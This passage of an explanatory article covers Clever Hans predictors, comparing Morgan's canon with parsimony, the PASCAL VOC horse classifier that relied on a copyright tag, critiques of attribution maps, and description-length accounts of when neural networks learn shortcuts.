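# Clever Hans predictors: when the lowest explanation of a system's behaviour is also the shortest

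## Lower explanations and shorter explanations

A Clever Hans predictor is a trained computer model whose correct answers depend on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the available data but has no stable connection with it. The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small, unintended movements by the person asking the questions. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name for a recurring problem in which a model scores well on a test of some ability and someone then finds a way to score well without it. Animal psychologists have argued for more than a century about how to choose between explanations in such cases, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

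The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) had a dog that learned to let itself out through a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Halina's entry on Morgan's canon in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2026) reproduces his picture of it. Perhaps the dog understood that the latch held the gate shut and that raising it would free the gate. This is a competence explanation, in which the animal has the ability its performance suggests. Or perhaps the dog once lifted the latch by accident, got out, and repeated what had worked until it became a habit. This is a deflationary explanation, which accounts for the performance without that ability.

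The habit explanation is the *lower* of the two because it credits the dog with less sophisticated processing, but it may not be the *shorter*. The shorter explanation is the one that takes less to state in total, counting both its rule and the observations the rule leaves unexplained. "The dog understands latches" takes four words, while the habit explanation has to assume an accident and a run of repetitions that perhaps nobody saw. Fitzpatrick argues more generally in *Against Morgan's Canon* that an explanation by association can require more assumptions about an animal's past experience with the task than an explanation by cleverer learning.

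Suppose someone fits a new latch that opens when pushed down, and the dog keeps lifting. The competence explanation now needs an exception for this latch, and another for each further kind the dog fails to open, while the habit explanation covers all the failures without any additions. The dog's behaviour with the new latch can therefore change which explanation is shorter, but not which is lower.

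### Morgan's canon

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan set out a rule for choosing between explanations of an animal's behaviour, which later psychologists called Morgan's canon. Under this rule, an investigator may not attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if it could equally come from "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". The scale was evolutionary. Morgan held that higher faculties had evolved from lower ones, so some of the higher ones might not yet have evolved in a given animal. An investigator therefore needed good evidence before assuming that the animal had them.

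Morgan considered three ways to compare an animal's mind with a human one. A dog might have the human faculties up to a certain level and none above it, or it might have all of them, uniformly reduced. Morgan thought it likelier that each faculty varies separately, so that a dog could surpass a human in the lowest faculty and fall short in the others by different amounts, and some animals could lack the highest altogether. Morgan admitted that this scheme was the hardest to apply. Under it, an animal can match a human performance without having the faculty a human would use. In the 1903 edition, Morgan reworded the canon in terms of processes instead of faculties and added that it does not rule out a higher interpretation where there is independent evidence of the higher processes in the same animal.

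Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace Morgan's reasoning to two premises: an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces a behaviour, that behaviour is not evidence of a new advantage. Most philosophers had considered the argument fatally flawed, and Sober had also written that it fails before he changed his mind.

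Psychologists today mostly use "lower" without referring to an evolutionary scale. As Fitzpatrick describes current usage, reflexes and basic conditioning rank below reasoning about means and ends, and thinking about the world ranks below thinking about one's own or another's thoughts. Critics doubt that every pair of explanations can be ranked this way, but this usage also applies to machines, which have no place on Morgan's evolutionary scale.

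Morgan's argument does not rest on simplicity. Morgan anticipated the objection that the canon may shut our eyes to the simplest explanation, because it is simpler to say that an animal reasoned than to work out how a mass of practical experience led it to the same action. Morgan granted that in many cases this may well seem simpler, but answered that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Science accepted evolution although creation by a single command is a simpler explanation. It also accepted that a stream wore away the canyon of the Colorado over long ages of changing weather, although a sudden rift in the earth's crust would explain the canyon more simply.

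Morgan had a further reply, which is more useful for judging machines. The higher explanation is simple only for someone who has already assumed a correspondingly complex mind in the dog. A short theory can suppose a great deal going on inside a system, and an observer may need a long description to cover what a simple mechanism does.

Psychologists have often treated lower explanations and shorter explanations as the same thing. In *Morgan's Canon*, Thomas (2019) traces the reading of the canon as a law of parsimony, or a preference for the simplest explanation, to 1896, two years after Morgan's book appeared. Thomas found that 18 of 32 textbooks on the history of psychology published between 1991 and 2005 presented the canon this way. In *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, Thomas (1998) suggests that parsimony may in some respects have been the opposite of what Morgan intended. According to Halina,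 the parsimony reading is still dominant.

The habit persists partly because "simple" has so many meanings. Voudouris lists nine definitions of a simpler hypothesis about animal behaviour in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, and some of them contradict one another. Associative learning (the gradual strengthening of links between events, or between actions and their results) counts as simple if simple processes are the ones most widespread among animals, but it can count as complicated if they are the ones that need the least experience to produce a behaviour. Voudouris also says that "simple hypothesis" is shorthand for a hypothesis about a simple process. This shorthand is harmless unless someone defends the hypothesis by arguing that short theories are better.

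### Counting kinds and counting numbers

In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober observes that the canon is a preference for certain kinds of parameters, while parsimony as statisticians measure it depends on the number of parameters. A parameter is a quantity in a model whose value has to be estimated from data. A model that includes only low-level processes can have many more parameters than one that includes a high-level process.

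Sober's illustration uses experiments that Hare and colleagues published in 2000 and 2001. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for the same food. When an opaque barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal, the subordinate tended to go for that piece. The subordinate showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. In trials without barriers, the subordinate took the food more often if the dominant had been absent when the experimenters hid it.

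On the higher explanation the subordinate forms beliefs about what the dominant animal has seen. A model of this needs two parameters: the probability of taking the food when the subordinate believes that the dominant did not see it, and the probability when it believes that the dominant did. The lower explanation does without beliefs about seeing. It gives the subordinate beliefs about opaque barriers, about transparent barriers and about who was present at the hiding, each with its own pair of probabilities, which makes six parameters. To compare the two, Sober uses a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

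score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term rewards fit and the second charges for complexity. The six-parameter model will fit at least a little better, having more to adjust, but it wins only if the extra fit adds more than four to the first term. Sober does not say that it would fail to. The answer depends on the data, and on an assumption needed to make the models testable at all, namely that the physical set-up fixes what the subordinate believes.

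Sober argues that a psychological model need not contain a parameter for everything the animal must have. A chimpanzee must draw energy from its food, for example, but no one expects the model to include digestion. This is his reply to a possible objection, that a chimpanzee with beliefs about what another sees must also have beliefs about barriers, so the higher model should include parameters for both. Requiring the higher model to include all the lower model's parameters would rule out in advance that a higher explanation could be more parsimonious.

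Both sides of the dispute over whether chimpanzees read minds have appealed to parsimony. Sceptics point out that everyone already grants chimpanzees the capacity to represent behaviour, so mindreading would be an additional one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, their opponents answer that the sceptics need a new behavioural rule for every experimental result and can produce it only after seeing the result. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* entry on Ockham's razor concludes that different notions of parsimony can favour different explanations. Here the sceptics have the lower explanation and their opponents claim the shorter one, and both can be right.

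### Four combinations

The length of an explanation includes its list of exceptions. Otherwise, anyone could shorten a rule by ignoring the cases it gets wrong, and comparing lengths would be pointless. Suppose a cat runs to the kitchen when its owner calls its name at mealtimes, but ignores its name when no one is opening a tin, and comes to the sound of a tin even when no one has called. "It knows its name" is a very short rule, but each time the cat ignores its name or comes uncalled is an exception that adds to the length of the explanation. "It comes to the sound of the tin" covers all these cases. Statisticians can measure a rule and its exceptions exactly, in bits, but a rough count is enough for many everyday cases.

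An explanation can stand to its rival in four ways.

| Compared with its rival | Behaviour | The explanation | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and shorter | A cat comes when called at mealtimes | It comes to the sound of the tin | It knows its name, with exceptions for the days when it ignored the name or came uncalled |
| Lower but longer | A driver reaches the office whichever streets are closed | The driver has memorised a separate list of turns for each closure | The driver knows the layout of the town |
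| Higher but shorter | A viewer laughs at the right moments in a foreign film without subtitles | The viewer understands the language | The viewer reacts to the music at one joke, an actor's face at the next, and so on to the end |
| Higher and longer | A robot vacuum cleaner stops at the top of the stairs | It recognises stairs, with an exception for every black rug at which it also stops | It stops wherever the floor reflects too little light to its sensor |

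When two explanations differ in both height and length, the lower one is either the shorter or the longer. For the cat and the vacuum cleaner, the lower explanation is also the shorter, so a person who cares about either measure will choose it. For the driver and the film viewer, the lower explanation is the longer. Applying the canon by itself would lead us to explain the driver by memorised lists and the film viewer by a string of separate reactions, but few people would believe that a driver who copes with a closure new to everyone is relying on memorised lists.

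### Cues and shortcuts

In machine learning, the deflationary explanation is usually that the system relies on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the data at hand but has no stable connection with it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that must sort photographs into land birds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model that uses only the background will sort most of the pictures correctly but misclassify a land bird beside a lake.

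Under their formal definition, a correlation between an input feature and the target is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A feature may match the label in every picture of a dataset and still be spurious. Which features are spurious depends on the task. If the designers wanted a model that classifies habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Some spurious correlations hold in the world at large, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how the data was collected, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature.

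In shortcut learning, a model learns to rely on a spurious cue, so it performs well on familiar data but fails when the cue is absent or misleading. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives the general account, defining a shortcut as a solution that works on the training data but is not the intended one. Ordinary training does little to prevent shortcut learning. The bird model receives pictures and labels, which do not specify what makes a bird a waterbird. A model whose correct answers rest on such a shortcut is a Clever Hans predictor, a term used in the title of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019). A test set from the same source as the training data often fails to expose the shortcut, because the cue is there too.

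Geirhos and colleagues propose a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning": do not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains what it does. They recall an animal experiment in which rats that seemed to see colours were relying on smell. The word "adequately" matters because a lower explanation is not always a shorter one. "It goes by the background" is a lower explanation of the bird model than "it recognises birds". If the model mislabels nearly every land bird beside a lake, the background explanation is also shorter, since the recognition explanation has to list all those errors as exceptions. But if the model gets most of those birds right, the background explanation has the longer list of exceptions. Its defender may add a second cue to remove some of them, then a third, until the explanation, though still lower, takes longer to state than the ability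 it was meant to replace. The evidence for any particular model therefore has to show whether a deflationary explanation is both lower and shorter, not just whether one exists.

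## The image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. Researchers used it for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of the horse pictures came from the same online archive of horse photographs and so carried a source tag, a small copyright notice at the bottom or in the lower left corner. Nobody seems to have noticed the connection between the tag and the horse label until Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found, in *Analyzing Classifiers*, that one of the two classifiers they compared relied on the tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and largely the same team, added the experiments that made the case well known.

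### Two models with nearly the same score

One of the models was a Fisher vector classifier, a type common before deep neural networks. It first describes many small, overlapping patches of the picture by the directions of their edges. It then compares the patches with 256 typical patches learned from the training pictures, and records how they differ on average from the typical ones. It does this separately for the whole picture, three strips and four quarters, and joins the eight results into one long list of numbers, the Fisher vector. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score for "horse". Because each region has its own numbers, the classifier can give a large weight to a pattern in the lower left quarter and ignore the same pattern elsewhere.

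The other model was a deep neural network that had already learned to sort pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. The team then trained it further on PASCAL VOC pictures.

The team compared the models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the test pictures from most to least likely to show a horse. A model scores 100 if it ranks every horse picture above all the others, and lower if it ranks pictures without horses above some of them. The older Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45 for horses and the network 81.60. The network was clearly better on most other classes, scoring 74.04 against 49.58 for sheep and 76.17 against 42.28 for dogs. Its mean over all twenty classes was 72.12, against 59.99 for the Fisher vector classifier. Horses were therefore one of that classifier's best classes, and nothing in the scores suggested that it recognised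 them differently from the network.

### From a score to an attribution map

To see what the scores depended on, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method produces an attribution map, a picture of how much each part of the input is said to have contributed to the output. It starts with the model's score for "horse" and passes it backwards through the stages of the calculation. At each stage, every unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

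*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of a unit *j* in the later stage, *z*ᵢⱼ is unit *i*'s contribution to *j*, and *R*ᵢ is the relevance that unit *i* receives from all the later units it fed. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 received a contribution of 2 from one unit and 1 from another. The first gets 4 of the 6 and the second gets 2. The process ends at the pixels, whose relevances should add up to the original score. A pixel with positive relevance counted towards "horse", and one with negative relevance counted against it.

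For the Fisher vector classifier, the method first divides the score among the numbers in the Fisher vector. It then divides each number's share among the patches that produced it, and spreads each patch's share evenly over the pixels the patch covers. The maps are therefore coarser than the network's. Contributions to a Fisher vector can be positive or negative, and if they nearly cancel out, the method divides by a number close to zero and the shares become very large. The team added a stabilising term to prevent this, but the shares then no longer add up exactly to the score. For the network, they used a different version of the rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

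For a picture of a horse and rider, the network's map highlighted both. The Fisher vector classifier's map of the same picture had most of its relevance on the source tag in the lower left corner. That corner also stood out when the team averaged the classifier's maps over many horse pictures.

### Sorting the maps into groups

A person can inspect a few maps this way, but not thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts a model's maps into groups of similar ones. SpRAy shrinks each map, in this case to a 20 by 20 grid, and links it to the maps most like it. It then calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents these links. If the groups were completely separate, there would be one zero eigenvalue for each group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the investigator looks for several eigenvalues close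 to zero followed by a jump.

The eigenvalues suggested that the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. Someone still had to look at the maps in each group to see what they had in common. The relevance was on a horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport in another. In the remaining two groups it was on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The paper counts these as four strategies for recognising a horse, although two of them use the same cue.

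The team ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves and on the network's maps, and found only one group each time. The earlier groups therefore did not simply reflect photographs that looked alike overall.

### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

The team then carried out cue interventions, which remove or add a suspected cue and leave the rest of the input unchanged. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had tested Clever Hans both ways, by withholding the questioner's head movements and by producing them deliberately.

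When the team edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The network's output hardly changed, so the editing had probably not spoiled the picture. For the opposite test, the team placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse, but it did detect one when the team added the tag to the same picture. The meadow was in both versions, so it cannot explain the change, though it may have made the change easier if grass already counted somewhat in favour of "horse".

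To look beyond these individual pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the horse pictures in the test set into those with the tag and those without, and compared the share of each group that each model recognised. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures, while the network recognised about the same share of both. This comparison is weaker evidence than the edits, because pictures from one archive may be alike in other ways, but it suggests that the edited pictures were not isolated cases.

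For a tagged picture, the explanation that the classifier detects the tag is both lower and shorter than the explanation that it recognises horses. The second explanation needs exceptions for the horse that the classifier missed and the car that it accepted as a horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why only one of the models used the tag. The Fisher vector classifier has separate numbers for each region of a picture, so it can easily use a pattern that keeps appearing in the same place, and the PASCAL VOC training set is small and not very varied. The network had already learned from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), so it had useful features for recognising horses before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. The team also trained the Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and the network on the 2012 edition, and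 this difference in training pictures could partly explain why the network didn't use the tag.

### How much the tag explains

The horse classifier has become a stock example of shortcut learning, usually described as relying on only one cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a model "predicting horse because of a copyright tag in the corner". Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, describes systems designed to classify horses that relied on copyright watermarks. The 2019 paper says in one place that the classifier relied mainly on the tag, which encourages this reading. The horse classifier did exist, but the popular story of a neural network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks is poorly documented. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory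 versions of that story and finds no primary source for any of them.

The tag cannot explain most of the classifier's success with horses, because about four fifths of the horse pictures did not have it. A classifier that used only the tag would rank the tagged horses first and scatter the rest at random among thousands of pictures without horses, so its average precision would be well under 40. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45. Its residual performance, meaning how much better than chance it did on pictures without the tag, must therefore have been high.

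Hurdles may account for some of this, but the evidence is much weaker than for the tag. Many of the untagged horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and one of the four groups of maps showed relevance on hurdles. The team reports no test in which it removed a hurdle from a horse picture or added one to a picture of something else. It compared pictures with and without hurdles, and found that both models recognised horses better when a hurdle was present. Yet the network's maps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees, and none on the hurdle. The team attributes the network's better results to the camera angle, because photographers often take jumping horses from the front, which gives a tall, narrow view that the network recognises well. The same could be true of the Fisher vector classifier, since its maps are the only evidence that it used the hurdles themselves.

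The pictures in which the relevance was on the horse and rider best support the competence explanation, but they do not establish it. Bach and colleagues found that in sheep pictures the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's outline. A relevance map can therefore highlight the right object even when the model uses only a simple feature of it.

"It reads the tag" becomes a long explanation when applied to the whole classifier, because every untagged horse that the classifier ranks highly has to be listed as an exception. A defender can extend the rule to "it reads the tag, or sees hurdles, or sees a horse with a rider", which covers many more images. But this rule is longer than the original, and its last part comes close to admitting that the classifier can recognise horses, which the explanation was supposed to avoid.

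Making the deflationary explanation more general can also keep it short. Perhaps the classifier adds up small local patterns that tend to go with a label, whether or not they belong to the object. This would explain the tag and the hurdles, and it fits what the team found in other classes. In boat pictures, most of the relevance in the classifier's maps was on the water, and boats that hid part of the water often counted against "boat". The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", and its map showed strong evidence against "boat". In aeroplane pictures, it relied partly on the sky.

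Bach and colleagues measured this use of surroundings by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the box around an object by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes and low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Those last three all appear in similar streets, so the street does not help to tell them apart. The general explanation accounts for these results in one sentence, but it does not identify which patterns matter in which class, so predicting the answer for a particular picture still requires the list.

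### Do the maps show what a model has learned?

The evidence about hurdles, water and sky comes mostly from attribution maps, so its strength depends on how well the maps reflect what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, argue that the maps mostly reflect which parts of a picture stand out. With the horse classifier in mind, they designed an experiment in which they controlled whether a watermark was useful.

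They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type for images, on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the average scores as AUROC × 100, the percentage of randomly chosen pairs of one cat and one dog picture that a model ranks correctly. Guessing would score 50.

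| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.32 | 78.98 | 86.32 |
| Half of each | 88.68 | 88.59 | 89.24 |
| None | 84.73 | 87.09 | 89.77 |

The models in the top row had learned the shortcut. They had the best score when the watermark reliably indicated the animal, but lost more than 13 points when it appeared equally often on cats and dogs. They still scored 86.32 without any watermarks, so they had also learned a good deal about cats and dogs, and the cue explains only part of their behaviour, as with the horse classifier.

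Clark and colleagues then made attribution maps with five methods, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. A value of 2 means those pixels received twice as much importance as the average pixel. If the maps showed what the models had learned, the value should have been clearly highest for the models that had learned the shortcut. The next table gives the relevance propagation results for dog pictures, each tested with and without the watermark.

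| Watermarks in training | Stabilised rule, watermark present | Stabilised rule, watermark absent | Separate-signs rule, watermark present | Separate-signs rule, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.84 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| Half of each | 1.65 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| None | 2.17 | 1.21 | 2.87 | 1.15 |

The watermark was highlighted in all three cases, most strongly for the models that had never seen one in training. Across the five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in these values. Whether the watermark had been a useful or an uninformative cue in training accounted for at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, also highlighted the watermark.

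In a further test, Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that encode light and dark, so that high values stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the models retrained on them performed about as well as before. But the watermark now lowered the importance that the stabilised rule assigned to its area, while still raising the importance assigned by the separate-signs rule.

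These results mean that an investigator cannot infer a shortcut from a bright patch on a map. The lettering in the corner of the horse picture and the bars of a hurdle might both have lit up simply because they have sharp edges. This especially weakens the case that the classifier relied on hurdles, since the maps are the main evidence for it.

However, the maps may still show what affects the models' outputs. The models trained without watermarks scored 89.77 on unmarked pictures but only 84.73 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had a watermark. The unfamiliar watermark was therefore changing their outputs, so a map that highlighted it could correctly show what affected the output but be misleading about what the model had learned. The maps are harder to defend for the models trained with watermarks on half of each class, because those models' scores barely changed between test sets.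 Clark and colleagues mention that even such a model might use the watermark, because it has to subtract the watermark's effect from the animal underneath. In that case the map would be highlighting something the model uses, but not a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues also departed from the original study by testing convolutional networks instead of a Fisher vector classifier. They ignored the sign of the relevance, so evidence for and against an answer counted alike. Their watermark covered about 12% of the picture, while the source tag was small. In the 2019 maps, the tag lit up only for the Fisher vector classifier, though it should have lit up on both maps if prominence were all that mattered. This is some evidence that the maps reflected a difference between the models, although the 2019 team used different rules to make them.

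Bach and colleagues, who developed the method, had earlier scrambled parts of a picture in order of relevance, and the Fisher vector classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled them in random order. This shows that the maps are better than chance at finding parts that matter. It does not answer the new objection, because scrambling the most conspicuous parts first would probably also beat a random order.

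Two members of the 2019 team, Müller and Montavon, have since put more weight on altered pictures. They contributed to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), which states that attribution methods can miss a model's reliance on size, position or colour, and cannot highlight the absence of a feature. Absence matters for the cats and dogs because, in the 80/20 collection, a missing watermark is as good a sign of a cat as a watermark is of a dog.

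Their own method generates a slightly changed picture that reverses the model's decision, and a person or another model judges whether the relevant feature has really changed. If it has not, the picture goes into the training set with its original label. Delzer and Bender compared several ways to correct models and found this one the most consistently effective. They also found that SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with data in which very few pictures break the link between cue and label.

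The challenge does not undermine the source tag experiments, because their evidence was the change in the classifier's answer, and the maps were used only to choose where to cut. If the maps had highlighted the tag only because it was conspicuous, removing it would not have changed the answer. Clark and colleagues use the same kind of evidence when they conclude from the scores, without any maps, that some of their models had learned a shortcut.

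In their results, an unfamiliar watermark lowered the scores of models that had never learned to use one, so a changed answer does not by itself show that a model had learned the cue. The direction of the change matters. Adding the source tag to the picture of a car raised the score for "horse", the class that the tag had accompanied in training, and removing it from a picture of a real horse lowered that score. A general disturbance would be unlikely to do both. A stricter test would paste other lettering of the same size into the same corner, to see whether the classifier needs this particular tag.

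### A cue in the neural network

The neural network had a different spurious cue, in the aeroplane class. It accepts only square pictures, so the team had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this often produced plain blue bands along the top and bottom. SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane maps with relevance on these bands, a pattern the team had missed when inspecting the maps by eye.

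Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the cue by changing how they filled out the pictures. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score, and bands at the top and bottom raised it more than bands at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, so the bands explain some of the variation in its scores but not its ability to recognise aeroplanes.

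## Coloured digits: predicting when a network learns the shortcut

Comparing the lengths of rival explanations for the horse classifier meant roughly counting the pictures each left unexplained. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) measured length in bits instead, using an artificial task in which they controlled every cue. From these measurements they predicted how many training examples a neural network would need before it switched from relying on one feature of its pictures to relying on another. They used the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best account of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete record of it, including the bits needed to state the account itself.

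### Bits for the rule and bits for the labels

Suppose someone wants to record the correct label of every picture in a collection, for a reader who already has the pictures. One way is to describe a model that predicts the labels, and then to add whatever the reader needs to correct its predictions. The total length is

total = *L*(*p*) + Σᵢ −log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the model, which gives a probability to each possible label of a picture, *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th picture and *y*ᵢ is its correct label. *L*(*p*) is the model length, the number of bits needed to describe the model. The sum is the label length, the number of bits needed to record the labels for someone who has the model. A label the model gave a probability of 1 needs no bits, because that person can work it out from the model. A label with a probability of ½ needs 1 bit, one with ¼ needs 2 bits, and one with 1/1,000 needs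 almost 10. The label length therefore works like a list of exceptions, but it also adds a little for correct answers that the model was unsure of.

If some labels are random errors, no model can predict them, and every model has to pay for them. Marty and colleagues subtract this shared amount. For a dataset of *N* examples, the comparison between models then depends on

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

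where *D*(*p*) is the average number of excess bits per label, meaning bits beyond what a perfect model would need. (Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's.) The model cost stays the same however large the dataset is, while the excess label cost grows with every example.

In a hypothetical example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.5 excess bits per label, while a sound rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and uses 0.1 excess bits per label.

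| Training examples | Total for the shortcut | Total for the sound rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 + 250 = 350 | 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 |
| 2,250 | 100 + 1,125 = 1,225 | 1,000 + 225 = 1,225 |
| 10,000 | 100 + 5,000 = 5,100 | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 |

The sound rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but 0.4 fewer bits to encode each label, so their totals are equal at 900 / 0.4 = 2,250 examples. A learner that always chose the shortest total would use the shortcut with fewer examples than that and the sound rule with more.

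### Measuring a rule by how quickly a network learns it

The number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model is easy to measure, because it is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training reduces. The number needed to describe the model itself is harder to measure. One could write out all of a network's weights, but Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that this works badly for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training pictures. Recording the labels without any model takes 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199,000 bits, while writing out the weights of a network that classifies the digits well takes more than 8.6 million bits at 32 bits per weight.

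Blier and Ollivier instead used prequential coding, which avoids sending the weights. In their explanation, Alice has the pictures and the labels, and Bob has only the pictures. They agree in advance on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels uncoded, and both train the network on them, getting the same weights because they follow the same procedure. Alice then uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels, which takes few bits wherever the predictions are good. Bob decodes the batch with his identical network, and both retrain on all the labels sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has every label and can train the same final network as Alice. The MNIST labels took 4,100 bits this way, about 2% of the uncoded length.

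Marty and colleagues divide the prequential total into two parts. One is what the labels would have cost if Bob had had the final network from the start. The rest is the extra cost of learning along the way, and they use this as their estimate of the model cost:

*L*(*p*_N) ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) + log₂ *p*_N(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)]

Here *p*ᵢ is the network trained on the examples before example *i*, and *p*_N is the final network. Suppose a network choosing between two labels guesses for the first 100 examples at 1 bit each, averages 0.5 bits for the next 100, and then settles at 0.2. The model's description length is the total number of bits above 0.2, which is 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.3 = 110 bits. By this measure, a rule is short if the network needs few examples to learn it. Retraining after every example would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained at widely spaced dataset sizes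 and used each network to encode a block of labels.

Researchers used this estimate for years without a proof that it measures the length of a model. The bits Alice sends encode labels and don't describe the weights directly. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) that the estimate is, on average, an upper limit on the number of bits needed to pick out the trained weights from those the training procedure could have produced. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels closely without memorising most of them. Three of the 99 networks they trained on photographs had learned so little that the estimate was negative, which is impossible for the length of a description.

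Memorising distorts the estimate because a network needs fewer bits to encode labels it has already seen. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this by measuring how many bits the final network needs to encode the labels of new examples. With random labels, their estimate is close to zero, since such labels contain nothing that would help with other examples.

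*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a complete count would also include the description of the learning procedure. Leaving it out does not affect a comparison between two rules for the same network, because the procedure adds the same amount to both.

### Colour, shape and watermarks

Marty and colleagues built their task from EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits. The network has to tell whether a digit is below 5. It should use the digit's shape, but the researchers could make shape less reliable by randomly flipping a fraction of the labels.

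Each digit is also red or green. The pictures belong to two groups, which the paper calls environments. In one group, digits labelled "below 5" are green and the others red, and in the other group the colours are reversed. If the groups are the same size, colour alone doesn't help predict the label. If one group is larger, a network can do fairly well by predicting the label from colour as if every picture belonged to that group.

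The third feature is a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each group has its own bank of random patterns, and each picture gets one from its group's bank. A network can use the watermark to identify a picture's group, then determine the label from the colour. To do so it has to memorise the patterns in both banks, so the experimenters could increase the amount of memorisation as much as they liked by adding patterns.

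They studied two scenarios in detail.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the two groups | 75% and 25% | Equal |
| Labels flipped at random | None | 15% |
| Watermarks | None | 50 patterns in each bank |
| Route that costs less to learn | Colour, right 75% of the time | Digit shape, right 85% of the time |
| Route that costs more to learn | Digit shape, always right | Colour and watermark together, always right |

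The percentages determine how many bits the rule with the longer description can save on labels. In scenario A, the best possible colour rule gives its preferred label a probability of 0.75, so encoding each label takes an average of 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25), or about 0.81 bits. A perfect shape rule needs no bits for the labels, so it saves about 810 bits per 1,000 examples, which can offset a model description that is 810 bits longer. In scenario B, the same calculation gives 0.61 bits per label for the shape rule.

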